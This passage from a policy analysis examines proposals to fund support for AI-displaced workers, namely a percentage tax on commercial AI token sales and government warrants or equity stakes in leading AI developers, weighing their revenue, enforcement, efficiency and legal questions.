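A second bill, from Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, would tax digital advertising, AI use "based on generated data" and the excess profits of AI firms, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). If the tax on AI use is charged on the quantity of data, it would have the same problems as a fixed charge per token. Kelly's fund would also start with $30 billion, which it would repay to the Treasury over time. Bores could do the same, since his plan might have to make payments before the tax had raised much.

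### Who would owe the tax

Many businesses get AI through a chain of companies. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model, and the cloud company passes $80 of that to the developer. A 3% tax would raise $2.40 if it applied only to the developer and $3 if it applied only to the cloud company. Taxing both would raise $5.40, or 5.4% of the customer's bill. H.R. 10044 covers both developers and sellers. Unless the Treasury gave the cloud company credit for tax the developer had already paid, companies that sell directly would have an advantage over those that use partners.

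Reports in September 2026 put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion. Axios later reported that this figure counted sales through partners in full, and that without that adjustment it was about $50 billion. Under a 3% tax, the difference would be about $600 million a year.

It is harder to decide how to tax software built on AI. A startup might charge law firms $1,000 a month for a contract-review tool that uses $100 worth of tokens from another company's model. If the startup counts as a seller of access to the model, it would owe $30 under a 3% tax on its revenue. If it counts as a customer, the model's developer would owe $3 on the tokens instead. Treating the startup as a customer makes more sense, because most of the $1,000 pays for the startup's own work. But a startup that had modified the model might fall under the bill's definition, so the definition needs to distinguish selling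 a model from selling a product that uses one.

Businesses that use AI could also owe the tax directly, as they do under state use taxes when a seller has not collected sales tax. Millions of businesses would then have to report their AI spending, whereas a tax collected from sellers would involve perhaps a few dozen large companies. Taxing users directly makes sense only as a fallback for purchases from sellers the US cannot compel to collect the tax.

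Casar wants AI providers to pay the tax rather than consumers, but providers facing the same tax would probably add at least part of it to their prices, as gas stations do with fuel taxes. Irwin and colleagues list who ultimately bears the cost among the questions economists still need to model.

### Consumers and small firms

In his article, Bores narrowed his tax to commercial use. Michigan State Senator Mallory McMorrow also proposed a token tax on commercial use, to fund apprenticeships, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). In his May article, Casar proposed taxing individuals as well, but at a lower rate than big corporations.

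Sellers can distinguish businesses from consumers fairly well, since businesses generally buy through commercial contracts. They would miss employees and freelancers who use personal subscriptions for work. A 3% tax would give people little reason to do this deliberately, because avoiding it would save 60 cents a month on a $20 plan. At 30%, the saving would be $6 a month, and whoever drafts the tax would have to worry about deliberate avoidance.

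Exempting small customers is a bad idea, because every seller would have to know the size of every buyer, and large companies could buy through small affiliates. Exempting small sellers is easier. The RAISE Act already applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, though a lower threshold would suit a tax better, since a startup can have substantial AI sales without being a large developer.

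### Models that companies run themselves

A company can download an open-weight model, which its developer has published for others to run, and use it on its own computers. The company then buys no tokens, so there is no price to tax. If the tax made paid services much more expensive, more companies would do this.

H.R. 10044 would make the company deploying the model pay, but only if it uses the model "to reduce workforce costs," according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). That test would be hard to apply. A bank that installs a model to answer customer questions might cut its call-center staff, keep them and answer more calls, or stop hiring and let the staff shrink over several years. It could describe any of these as improving service. The test also makes the tax inconsistent, because a bank that bought the same answers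 from OpenAI would bear the tax whether or not it cut staff.

A tax on market value would be simpler. Cloud companies sell access to many open-weight models, and the Treasury could use their prices. Say a bank runs 2 trillion tokens a year through a model that costs $0.50 per million tokens in the cloud. That use is worth $1 million, so a 2% tax would be $20,000. Measuring the tokens could cost the bank and the tax authority more than that. Congress could reasonably exempt in-house use with a market value below, say, $10 million a year. Irwin and colleagues treat self-hosted models as an open research problem, and no token tax is likely to solve it fully.

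### Foreign sellers and moving abroad

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, told Roll Call that taxing AI would slow it down and send it elsewhere. He would rather have the decisions made in the US than in China. The AI Daily Brief argued more narrowly that a tax on American providers works as a subsidy for foreign ones, because American companies would switch to them.

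Both objections are serious if the tax depends on where the seller is, but much weaker if it depends on where the customer is. Under a customer-based tax, an American company would owe the same percentage on a Chinese model as on an American one, and OpenAI could sell to customers in Germany without charging US tax. The European Union already requires foreign companies that sell digital services to its consumers to charge value-added tax. The US could similarly require large foreign AI sellers to register, and make business customers pay the tax themselves if a seller refused.

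Some AI use would escape the tax. A multinational could have its Irish subsidiary buy AI for employees in Ohio, so the tax would have to be based on where people use the service. Some use has no obvious location, such as an AI agent that runs overnight on a server and manages a global supply chain. At a low rate these losses are tolerable, because few companies would reorganize their purchasing to save 3% of their AI bill.

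Warnings about data centers moving overseas mostly concern other policies. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* quotes the Tax Foundation warning that ending tax breaks for US data centers could drive investment abroad, and Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute warning similarly about blocking data centers. A token tax based on the customer's location would be the same whether the data center was in Virginia or Norway. Lincicome also predicted that American demand is strong enough for companies to build the centers without subsidies, so a 3% tax on use seems unlikely to drive them out.

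### Checking what companies report

Auditing a percentage tax is mostly ordinary accounting. Tax officials can compare a seller's return with its invoices, its customers' deductions and its audited accounts. They need token counts only where there is no real price, as with free chatbots, AI included in other software, and models that a company runs for itself.

For those cases, Irwin and colleagues propose using cloud companies as auditors. The companies that run the computers already record how much computing each client uses and whether it is training a model or running one. Under the proposal they would:

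1. check the developer's token counts from the outside, without seeing the inner workings of the model;
2. if that fails, apply a standard tax based on average token use;
3. if that fails too, inspect the model's operation directly.

The paper cites research showing that developers can overstate token counts because customers cannot see everything a model generates. A developer that bills by the token has a reason to overreport tokens to its customers, and a token tax would give it a reason to underreport them to the government. Comparing the two sets of figures would expose the most obvious cheating.

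The arrangement is weakest where one company is both developer and cloud provider, as Google is. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same requirements to the combined company, but it would then be checking itself, so a government audit would have to replace the independent check. Cloud companies would also need to count tokens without reading customers' text, which may include medical records or legal advice.

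### How much it would raise

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported. A 3% tax on all of it would raise $1.5 billion a year, or about $5.60 for each of roughly 270 million US adults. Some of that revenue comes from people abroad, and some comes from personal subscriptions that Bores might exempt. If only half the revenue were taxable, the tax would raise $750 million a year.

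The Treasury would keep less than it collected, because companies would deduct the tax from their taxable profits or pass it on in ways that reduced other taxable income. Congress's estimators usually assume that a new excise tax reduces income and payroll tax revenue by roughly a quarter of what it raises. On that assumption, $1.5 billion in collections would net about $1.1 billion.

A total for the whole industry is harder to establish because Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell AI inside larger products, and a sale through a partner can appear in two companies' revenue. The table therefore shows how much the tax would raise at different levels of taxable sales. It does not subtract lost revenue from other taxes, and it assumes the tax would not reduce sales. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would be willing to pay the 10% rate on its own token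 use.

| Taxable AI sales per year | Raised at 3% | Per adult | Raised at 10% | Per adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion (about OpenAI's total) | $1.5 billion | $6 | $5 billion | $19 |
| $200 billion | $6 billion | $22 | $20 billion | $74 |
| $1 trillion | $30 billion | $111 | $100 billion | $370 |

Paying one million displaced workers $1,000 a month from a 3% token tax would require $400 billion in annual taxable sales, eight times OpenAI's revenue. The tax could therefore help a limited group of displaced workers if AI sales grew several times over, but even $1 trillion in annual sales would provide only about $9 a month for every adult.

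Other taxes would raise similar or larger amounts. Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon has proposed a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity for data centers, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) cites an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. That is fifty times what a 3% tax on OpenAI's revenue would raise.

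### The economists' case for exempting business use

Many economists object to taxing anything that businesses use to produce something else. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees made the classic argument in 1971. They showed that, under certain conditions, a government should not tax transactions between businesses, even if it badly needs revenue or wants to redistribute income, because it can meet those goals by taxing what people earn and buy. If it also taxes inputs, businesses change how they produce things, and the economy produces less from the same resources.

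Suppose a company can have documents translated by AI for $100 or by an older software system for $102. Without a tax, the company chooses AI. With a 3% tax, AI costs $103, so the company chooses the older system. The job now uses $102 of resources instead of $100, and the government collects nothing. Taxes on inputs can also build up along a supply chain, as each company pays tax on a price that already includes tax paid by its suppliers.

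In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) applied this reasoning to AI. The economists expect AI to erode taxes on labor, which supply about three-quarters of federal revenue, and want taxes on consumption to replace them. They think a token tax is sound when it falls on someone using a chatbot at home but harmful when it falls on AI used in manufacturing or research. They also oppose taxing computing power or robots for now. They think governments might have to tax what AI systems accumulate if those systems eventually run companies by themselves and reinvest the proceeds.

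Korinek and Lockwood propose almost the reverse of Bores's plan. They would tax a student using AI at home but not a company that used it to replace its accountants, while Bores would tax commercial use and might exempt the student. Irwin and colleagues side with Korinek and Lockwood, and would not tax a chatbot that one business sells to another.

Exempting business use protects AI investment, but companies displace workers mainly by using AI to produce things, and none of that use would be taxed. A general consumption tax would still apply to the final product, whether people or machines made it, but Korinek and Lockwood note that the US has no significant federal tax of that kind. Without one, the exemption would reduce Bores's plan to a tax on household chatbot use, which would not be a sensible way to pay for lost jobs.

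The economists have some ties to the industry. Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, and the company featured their token-tax ideas at a policy symposium, according to the Tax Foundation. They say Anthropic did not contribute to the analysis, and the argument for exempting inputs is much older than the company.

Diamond and Mirrlees's result depends on conditions that the US does not meet, including a government that can tax profits fully and set its other taxes well. US taxes already favor machines over people in some cases. An employee who earns $100 costs the company $107.65, because it also pays a share of the payroll tax. If AI can do the same work for $105, the company saves money by using AI, even though the worker would be cheaper without the payroll tax. A 3% token tax would raise the cost of AI to $108.15, so the company would keep the worker.

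Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates supports taxing tokens and robots for this reason. He argued that the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines" (quoted in Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The labor-law blog OnLabor reported that executives at the investment firm Bridgewater agree, and described the price of a token as effectively the wage for machine labor.

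But a small tax would rarely change whether an employer replaces a worker with AI. In the payroll example, a 3% tax makes a difference only if AI costs between about $104.50 and $107.65. If AI costs $20, the tax adds 60 cents and the employer still replaces the worker.

### Whether it would slow layoffs

Casar expects critics to say that the tax would slow the adoption of AI, and calls this "a feature as much as a bug" because workers would have more time to adapt. More notice does help workers such as bookkeepers, who can retrain or retire within two years but usually not within two months.

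But if AI's costs keep falling thirteenfold a year, a 3% tax would delay the day AI becomes cheaper than a given worker by about four days, and a 10% tax by about two weeks. To delay it by a year, the tax would have to make AI thirteen times as expensive. This calculation is rough because companies also wait for reliable products and reorganize slowly, and because Epoch's estimate concerns benchmarks rather than jobs. Still, it suggests that Casar's rates could not deliver the benefit he promises. It also gives less reason to fear, as Rounds does, that a tax would seriously slow American AI, at least at a rate near 3%.

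Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a tax can't both raise substantial revenue and sharply reduce AI use, because revenue shrinks as use falls. Since Bores wants his tax to pay for a dividend, he should favor a low rate and look elsewhere for protection against sudden layoffs.

A token tax is also the same for AI uses that displace workers and uses that don't. The Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* argues that AI sometimes replaces workers and sometimes makes them more productive, in ways that will keep changing. The article is about taxes on computing power, but its objection applies equally to token taxes. A hospital would pay the same rate on AI that writes up nurses' notes as on AI that replaces its billing department. Jacobs said that H.R. 10044 would tax certain uses "especially when they lead to job cuts,"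 but only the bill's rule for open-weight models depends on job cuts. Sorting every use by its effect on jobs would be far worse than a uniform tax, since companies would describe nearly everything as helping their staff.

### Revenue before profits

Gordon and Patel would prefer to tax income from capital more effectively, including corporate profits and capital gains. Their main concern is the national debt, which the Congressional Budget Office expects to rise from 101% of GDP to 175% by 2056. No likely token tax would make much difference to the debt. Bores has a smaller goal, though, and a tax too small to stabilize the debt might still pay for a program for displaced workers.

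The best argument for a token tax over a profits tax is that it would raise money sooner. Ramzanali says OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. OpenAI reportedly had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but a tax on sales would still raise money from the company. As Casar argues, there could then be money for displaced workers even if the layoffs came before the AI companies' profits. Gordon and Patel themselves say real revenue from a tax on windfall profits may be years away.

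A company that is losing money would have to raise prices, cut spending or get more money from investors to pay the tax, and a small developer could find that harder than OpenAI would. The companies that supply the industry's chips and data centers, however, are highly profitable, and a better corporate income tax would reach them now.

When the Times asked Casar why he preferred a tax on a business input to higher corporate taxes, he said that revenue from AI use would grow as unemployment grew, while corporate profits might have nothing to do with AI. That is a good reason to fund an insurance program with the tax, provided spending on AI keeps rising, but it does not answer the objection that the tax makes production less efficient. At 3% the loss of efficiency would probably be small enough to accept, but the argument gets weaker at the higher rates that H.R. 10044 would impose as unemployment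 rose.

Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, made the insurance case for the tax in Casar's announcement. She said that if Silicon Valley is wrong about AI replacing millions of jobs, the tax "will raise little revenue." But AI could sell very well by helping workers rather than replacing them, in which case the tax would raise a lot of money with little displacement to spend it on.

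Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models, the same rate at which H.R. 10044's transaction tax would start. According to Osmonbekov, he said the tax was not in his economic interest but was a "reasonable solution to the problem." In a January 2026 essay quoted by Roll Call, he warned other billionaires that if they did not support a good version of a tax on AI wealth, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob." His support is evidence that a leading developer could accept a 3% tax, but much weaker evidence that it could accept 10% or 20%. A tax that every competitor also paid would cost Anthropic less than the rate suggests.

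### A sample token tax

A drafter who wanted to keep Bores's focus on commercial use might write the tax this way, with illustrative numbers:

- the rate is 3% of the price of AI services sold to businesses for use in the US;
- the last company to sell access to the model pays, and sales to another registered seller are exempt;
- sellers with less than $100 million a year in AI sales are exempt, but cannot buy tax-free for resale;
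- foreign sellers above the same threshold must register, and business customers owe the tax on purchases from any that do not;
- AI that a company includes in other products, or runs for its own use, is taxed at market value once that value passes $10 million a year.

Suppose a developer sells a large cloud company $80 million worth of access to its model, and the cloud company resells that access to American businesses for $100 million. The developer owes nothing on its sale, and the cloud company owes 3% of the resale price, or $3 million. A startup that buys tokens from the cloud company for its contract-review tool pays the tax as part of its token bill and owes nothing more on what it charges law firms. If the cloud company includes its own model in office software at no extra charge, it estimates the market value of the tokens its business customers used and pays 3% of that.

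Without the rule about small sellers, a developer could sell $1 billion worth of access tax-free to twenty resellers, each just small enough to be exempt. The market-value rule would be the hardest to enforce, since a company could claim that its tokens were worth very little. The Treasury could require the company to value them at the price it charges outside customers for the same model.

The government should start collecting the tax as soon as it takes effect, even if AI Dividend payments have not begun. Waiting for the triggers would leave no reserve when the first payments were due. If taxable sales averaged $100 billion a year, three years of collection would put $9 billion into a reserve, not counting interest or lost revenue from other taxes. That would be enough to pay one million people $1,000 a month for nine months.

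## Taking a public stake through warrants

Warrants could raise far more than a 3% token tax, but only if AI companies become much more valuable. Suppose the government held warrants on 5% of OpenAI and 5% of Anthropic, with strike prices at double each company's value in early December 2026. The warrants would pay nothing until the companies had doubled in value, and about $160 billion if both tripled. Bores expects the companies to become that valuable only if they replace human labor on a large scale. But Anthropic's value rose about eightfold in the 14 months before its stock market debut, while US unemployment fell.

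### How a warrant pays

Suppose a company has 10 billion shares trading at $100 each, making it worth $1 trillion. The government receives warrants on 500 million shares, or 5%, with a strike price of $200 and ten years to use them. At $200 a share, the company would be worth $2 trillion.

1. If the share price rises to $150, the company is worth $1.5 trillion and the warrants pay nothing, because nobody would pay $200 for a share that costs $150 on the market.
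2. If the price reaches $300, the company is worth $3 trillion. The government can now pay $100 billion for shares worth $150 billion, a gain of $50 billion.
3. The government doesn't have to find the $100 billion. A warrant contract can let the holder take only the gain, here about 167 million shares worth $50 billion.
4. The government sells those shares to get cash for payments.
5. If the price never passes $200 in the ten years, the warrants expire and the government gets nothing.

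The table compares these warrants with two ways of owning shares outright. The amounts for the warrants and the 5% holding are one-time totals, while the 50% holding would pay its amount every year. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50% stake with a 5% annual payout.

| Company's value | Warrants on 5%, struck at $2 trillion | 5% of the shares | 50% of the shares, paying out 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
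| $1 trillion | $0 | $50 billion | $25 billion a year |
| $1.5 trillion | $0 | $75 billion | $37.5 billion a year |
| $2 trillion | $0 | $100 billion | $50 billion a year |
| $3 trillion | $50 billion | $150 billion | $75 billion a year |
| $5 trillion | $150 billion | $250 billion | $125 billion a year |

These figures don't include the effect of dilution. When someone uses a company's warrants, the company issues new shares, which makes each existing share worth slightly less. Dilution would cut the $50 billion gain to about $47.6 billion.

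With warrants, the government gives up any gain in share value below the strike price. In return, it asks less of the companies and has no votes in them until it exercises the warrants. It also loses nothing if the companies fail, provided it got the warrants for free.

The warrants would still cost shareholders something from the first day, because investors will pay for a chance at a large gain. Under the Black–Scholes formula, the standard way to price such a chance, the ten-year warrants in the example would be worth about $25 billion when the company issues them. This assumes a fairly volatile share price (annual volatility of 50%) and interest rates of 4%. Five-year warrants would be worth about $14 billion. Bores did not say how long his would last.

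### Setting the strike price

Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on November 19, their first day of trading, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). They then fell to roughly $82 and rose above $110 on December 1, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). At $110 a share, Anthropic is worth about $2 trillion, so the warrants in the example would already be close to paying out.

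OpenAI has no market price because it is still private. In October, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company had lowered the valuation it was seeking. It then raised $11 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). OpenAI's valuation would have to rise by 60% to reach a $2 trillion strike.

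A fair rule would therefore set each company's strike as a multiple of its own value. A strike at double the value would be $2.5 trillion for OpenAI and about $4 trillion for Anthropic. Those valuations are high but plausible, since Apple was worth $5.1 trillion in November and Microsoft $3.8 trillion. At triple, Anthropic's strike would be $6 trillion, more than any company is worth today. A strike that high might suit a program meant only for an economic upheaval, but it would probably leave the Treasury with nothing in a milder upheaval.

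The strike price also depends on the date chosen. Anthropic's price moved by about a third in the week before December 1, so a strike at double the price could have been $164 or $220. Averaging the price over several months would keep billions of dollars from depending on one unusual week. For OpenAI, the drafter would have to start from the price in a funding round. Investors in private rounds often get protections that ordinary shareholders lack, so the advertised valuation may overstate what an ordinary share is worth.

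The law should set the strike price per share rather than as a total company value. If a company worth $1 trillion bought another worth $1 trillion by issuing new shares, its total value would double with no gain for existing shareholders. The strike price would also have to adjust for stock splits, special dividends and spin-offs. Otherwise a company could move its AI business into a new firm, give shareholders the new firm's shares, and leave the government holding warrants on what remained.

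For some companies, no strike price would separate the value of AI from that of their other businesses. Google's models belong to Alphabet, which makes most of its money from advertising. Elon Musk's xAI is part of SpaceX, which was worth about $1.95 trillion in November and also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. A better rocket could raise SpaceX's value enough for warrants on its stock to pay billions.

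### Whether share prices follow job losses

Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025. If the government had then taken warrants on 5% of the company, with a strike price set at triple that valuation, the warrants would have been worth about $48 billion at the November 2026 offering price, ignoring dilution. That supports Bores's argument for acting early. But researchers had found no widespread displacement of workers by then, so the warrants would have paid out because Anthropic succeeded at selling AI, whether that AI replaced workers or helped them.

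A windfall that came before any layoffs would do no harm, because the government could save it. The warrants would fail if workers lost their jobs and no windfall came, which could happen in several ways.

Companies that use AI might keep most of the gains. Suppose an insurer replaces claims clerks who cost $80 million a year with AI that costs $4 million. The insurer saves $76 million, and if competition forces it to cut premiums, its customers get much of that. The AI developer gets only $4 million in revenue, and less in profit. If the insurer runs a free open-weight model on its own computers, the developer may get nothing.

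Chipmakers might also do better than AI developers. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, argued this to Fortune (2026) in July, naming Nvidia and Micron as the winners. The evidence since then is mixed. Nvidia was worth $3.6 trillion in November 2026, well below the $5 trillion it first reached in October 2025. Anthropic received 55% of business spending on direct access to language models, and its typical customer was generating about nine times as much revenue as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes. For now, at least one developer is capturing a lot of the value, as Bores's plan assumes.

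Share prices also reflect what investors expect. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that AI companies' valuations already rest on a vast transfer of wealth from labor to capital. If so, AI could displace millions of workers without surprising investors, and the share price might not rise enough for the warrants to pay. Warrants struck at double today's price therefore insure against AI exceeding the market's expectations rather than against job losses.

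Finally, AI shares could crash while people were losing their jobs, and the warrants would then pay nothing. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) questioned in August whether the leading developers would ever be sustainably profitable. A crash could cause a recession, and companies short of cash might replace more staff with the AI they already had.

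Extending the warrants to chipmakers and cloud companies would protect the public if those companies, rather than the developers, earned the profits. But covering the insurer in the example would mean taking warrants on nearly every large employer, and a tax on corporate profits would be simpler than that.

### What earlier stakes earned

The closest precedent is the rescue of Chrysler. In January 1980 the federal government agreed to guarantee up to $1.5 billion of loans to the carmaker, which was near bankruptcy. In exchange it received warrants to buy 14.4 million shares at $13 each, which was then above the market price. Chrysler borrowed $1.2 billion, recovered, and repaid the loans in 1983, seven years early. It then asked the government to give up the warrants. The Treasury auctioned them instead, and Chrysler bought them back for $311 million.

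In the 2008 financial crisis, the Treasury invested about $205 billion in 707 banks. Congress required it to take warrants too, so that taxpayers would share in any recovery. At publicly traded banks, the strike was the average share price over the previous 20 trading days, so the warrants were not out of the money in the way Bores wants. The warrants brought in about $8 billion, including $1.1 billion from Goldman Sachs. A congressional oversight panel found that the Treasury had sold warrants back to the first few banks for about two-thirds of what they were worth. Underpricing warrants in AI companies would be far more expensive, so the law should require public auctions.

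In August 2025 the Trump administration turned $8.9 billion in federal funding for Intel into 433 million shares, just under 10% of the chipmaker, at $20.47 each. It also received five-year warrants to buy another 5% at $20 a share, which it can exercise only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business. This condition could be useful to a drafter because it shows that a warrant can depend on an event as well as a price. The administration has since taken stakes in rare-earth miners and nine quantum computing firms, according to Quartz.

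The government has less to offer the leading AI companies in exchange for warrants than it had to offer Chrysler and the banks, which needed rescuing, or Intel, which was waiting for federal money. Anthropic, for example, raised $119.5 billion in November from stock market investors and companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

### Four ways to get the warrants

The government could buy the warrants. Congress would have to appropriate the money and authorize an agency to hold them, and the companies would have to agree to sell. At a fair price, the $1 trillion company's ten-year warrants would cost about $25 billion. The government would be paying in advance for an investment that might return nothing, even though the warrants were meant to raise money.

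The government could demand warrants as a condition of contracts or aid. Contracts alone offer little leverage. In 2025 the Defense Department gave four AI developers contracts worth up to $200 million each, and no company would trade $25 billion in warrants for one. Loans for power plants or access to federal land might be worth more. The agency would also need authority from Congress to ask for equity. After the Federal Reserve took almost 80% of the insurer AIG in return for a rescue loan in 2008, a federal court ruled that the Fed had no legal power to demand the shares, but awarded no damages to the shareholder who sued. An appeals court threw out that ruling in 2017 because the shareholder had no standing to sue, which left open whether the Fed had that power.

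Congress could instead impose a tax that companies pay in warrants. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, both law professors, base their case for a tax paid in stock on a 1929 Supreme Court decision. Maryland had required oyster packers to hand over a tenth of their empty shells, which it used to rebuild oyster beds. The Court allowed this because shells were "ordinary articles of commerce." The two professors say the same reasoning applies to company shares.

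The precedent offers limited support. A tenth of a packer's leftover shells is very different from half of a company, and a court might see a levy that large as a seizure of property, for which the Constitution requires compensation. The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax other than an income tax among the states by population. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court declined to say whether Congress could tax people's holdings without dividing the tax this way. A tax on the business of selling AI would be legally safer than a tax on owning AI shares.

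Warrants would be easier to defend than Sanders's proposal to take 50% of the stock because they take much less. But the company would have to create the warrants to pay, a problem that did not arise with oyster shells. Letting companies pay the warrants' appraised value in cash instead would probably reduce the legal risk.

The last option is for a company to give the government stock. Shareholders could sue directors for wasting the company's assets if they gave away billions of dollars of stock, so the directors would need to show some benefit to the company. A government agency generally needs legal authority to accept a gift, and Congress must approve spending from the proceeds. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* cites Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, who cautions that a president cannot create a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned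 investment fund) by executive order.

Of the four options, only a tax would cover every leading developer without needing their consent, so it fits Bores's plan best despite the legal risk.

### Sanders's 50% stake

Sanders released the text of S. 4825, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, on June 18, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Each company with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue would owe a one-time tax of 50% of its stock, due 90 days after enactment. The shares would go into a public fund that paid out 5% of its value every year. According to *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a summary of the bill, the fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion, so it would pay out $350 billion a year.

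It is unclear where that cash would come from. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* noted that the bill forbids the fund from selling its shares. Large technology companies pay dividends far below 5% of their value, and OpenAI is losing money. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, whose proposal Sanders adapted, assumed the fund would regularly sell some of its stock. A drafter should allow such sales, though they would shrink the public's stake unless the companies kept issuing shares to the fund.

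The size of the stake is also ambiguous. If a company with 100 shares paid the tax by issuing 50 new ones, the government would own a third of the company rather than half. Any law on warrants should likewise say whether its percentage applies before or after the company issues the new shares.

Sanders's plan would cover much more of the industry than Bores's, including data centers, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics. Companies such as Amazon and Microsoft would have 90 days to separate their AI businesses from the rest of their operations. Axios compared this to separating online from offline business in 1998. Warrants on the whole company would avoid the breakup, but the public would also profit from growth unrelated to AI.

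The biggest difference is that Sanders wants the public's shares to carry votes, while Bores asked only for a financial claim. Under Sanders's bill, a seven-member commission would use those votes to block decisions that harm Americans. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, and it will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

### Trump, Altman and voluntary stakes

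Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pitched a government stake to President Trump in early 2025. In the version officials later discussed, companies would donate shares and the returns could go to American households. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* that on June 5, 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and called the idea "a beautiful thing."

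By July, OpenAI had proposed giving the US government 5% of its shares, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026), though the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gave a range of 1% to 5%. Altman wanted the other leading AI companies to give 5% as well, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake at that point, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

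The talks were still at an early stage in July, and it is unclear how far they had progressed by December. The buyers named in Anthropic's private share sale in November were all chip and cloud companies.

At OpenAI's November valuation, 5% of its shares would be worth $62.5 billion. Ten-year warrants on the same 5%, with a strike price of double that valuation, would be worth about $32 billion under the earlier assumptions. A company negotiating a voluntary deal might therefore prefer to grant warrants, as Bores proposes, while a government that wanted money soon would prefer the shares.

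Bearer-Friend and Polcz call voluntary deals "another form of corruption," because they expect companies to get lighter regulation in return. They also warn that a later administration could undo a contract more easily than a law. Their suspicion of corruption is reasonable, because a company that donates billions to the government that regulates it will probably expect something for it, even without a written agreement. A uniform tax leaves much less room for such a trade.

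### Conflicts of interest, control and bailouts

The government already buys from AI companies, taxes them and investigates them. DeHaven argues that the government could not stay neutral if it also owned part of them. Defenders of public ownership answer that an independent fund could hold the shares, as in Sanders's plan. This arrangement would keep regulators away from daily decisions about the stake, but Congress and the president would still know that a tough ruling could reduce the money for payments.

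Warrants make one part of this conflict worse by making large gambles attractive. Their holder gains from a big success but loses little more from a disaster than from a modest disappointment. Suppose the $1 trillion company in the example could take a risk with an even chance of raising its value to $3 trillion or destroying it. A government with 5% of the shares would gain $25 billion on average but could lose $50 billion. If it instead held warrants about to expire, it would have an even chance of collecting $50 billion and would lose nothing if the gamble failed. That is a bad incentive for a government responsible for policing catastrophic risks from AI. The people who write and enforce safety rules should have no role in managing the warrants or spending the proceeds.

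David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, is more worried about political control. He warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could let officials use AI to shape what people believe. But he also blamed AI executives for frightening the public and wrote that he "could almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax." Bearer-Friend and Polcz want the public to have a say in the companies' decisions and expect a bipartisan commission to protect its role from political pressure.

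Sacks's objection is strong against a 50% voting stake but much weaker against warrants that the government can settle only in cash or nonvoting shares. Officials also have power over AI companies without owning any stock. Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite the executive branch forcing Anthropic to take its Fable model offline. Foreign customers might still be wary. Quartz suggested that allies could start to distrust American AI companies with government owners, as the United States distrusted the Chinese telecom company Huawei.

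Senator Elizabeth Warren fears a disguised bailout. She argues that a government with a financial stake in OpenAI or Anthropic would have a reason to rescue the company if its investments failed. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund's money for bailouts, but a later Congress could still use other money. Warrants address her concern better than shares do, because the government would have less to lose. If a $1 trillion company collapsed, a government with 5% of the shares would lose $50 billion, while one with warrants far out of the money would lose only a chance at future gains, which it should never have counted in its budget.

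Taking any stake also dilutes existing shareholders, who include pension funds and people with retirement accounts. Axios asked whether that would take from the Americans the plan is meant to help. It would take from some savers, but the richest 10% of US households own nearly 90% of household-owned stock. Payments spread evenly across the public would therefore leave most people better off.

In *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies' Riches*, Stanford criticizes all these proposals for leaving the equity with the government. Giving warrants directly to citizens would remove the conflict of interest, but many people would sell early for a small sum, and some of them would later lose their jobs. Holding the warrants in common makes more sense for an insurance program.

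### Warrants that respond to job losses

A drafter could borrow the idea behind Intel's conditional warrants and lower the strike price if displacement occurs. The terms might look like this, with illustrative numbers:

- every developer of frontier AI worth more than $100 billion issues warrants on 5% of its shares, or pays their appraised value in cash;
- the warrants last ten years, and the strike is double the average share price over the previous six months;
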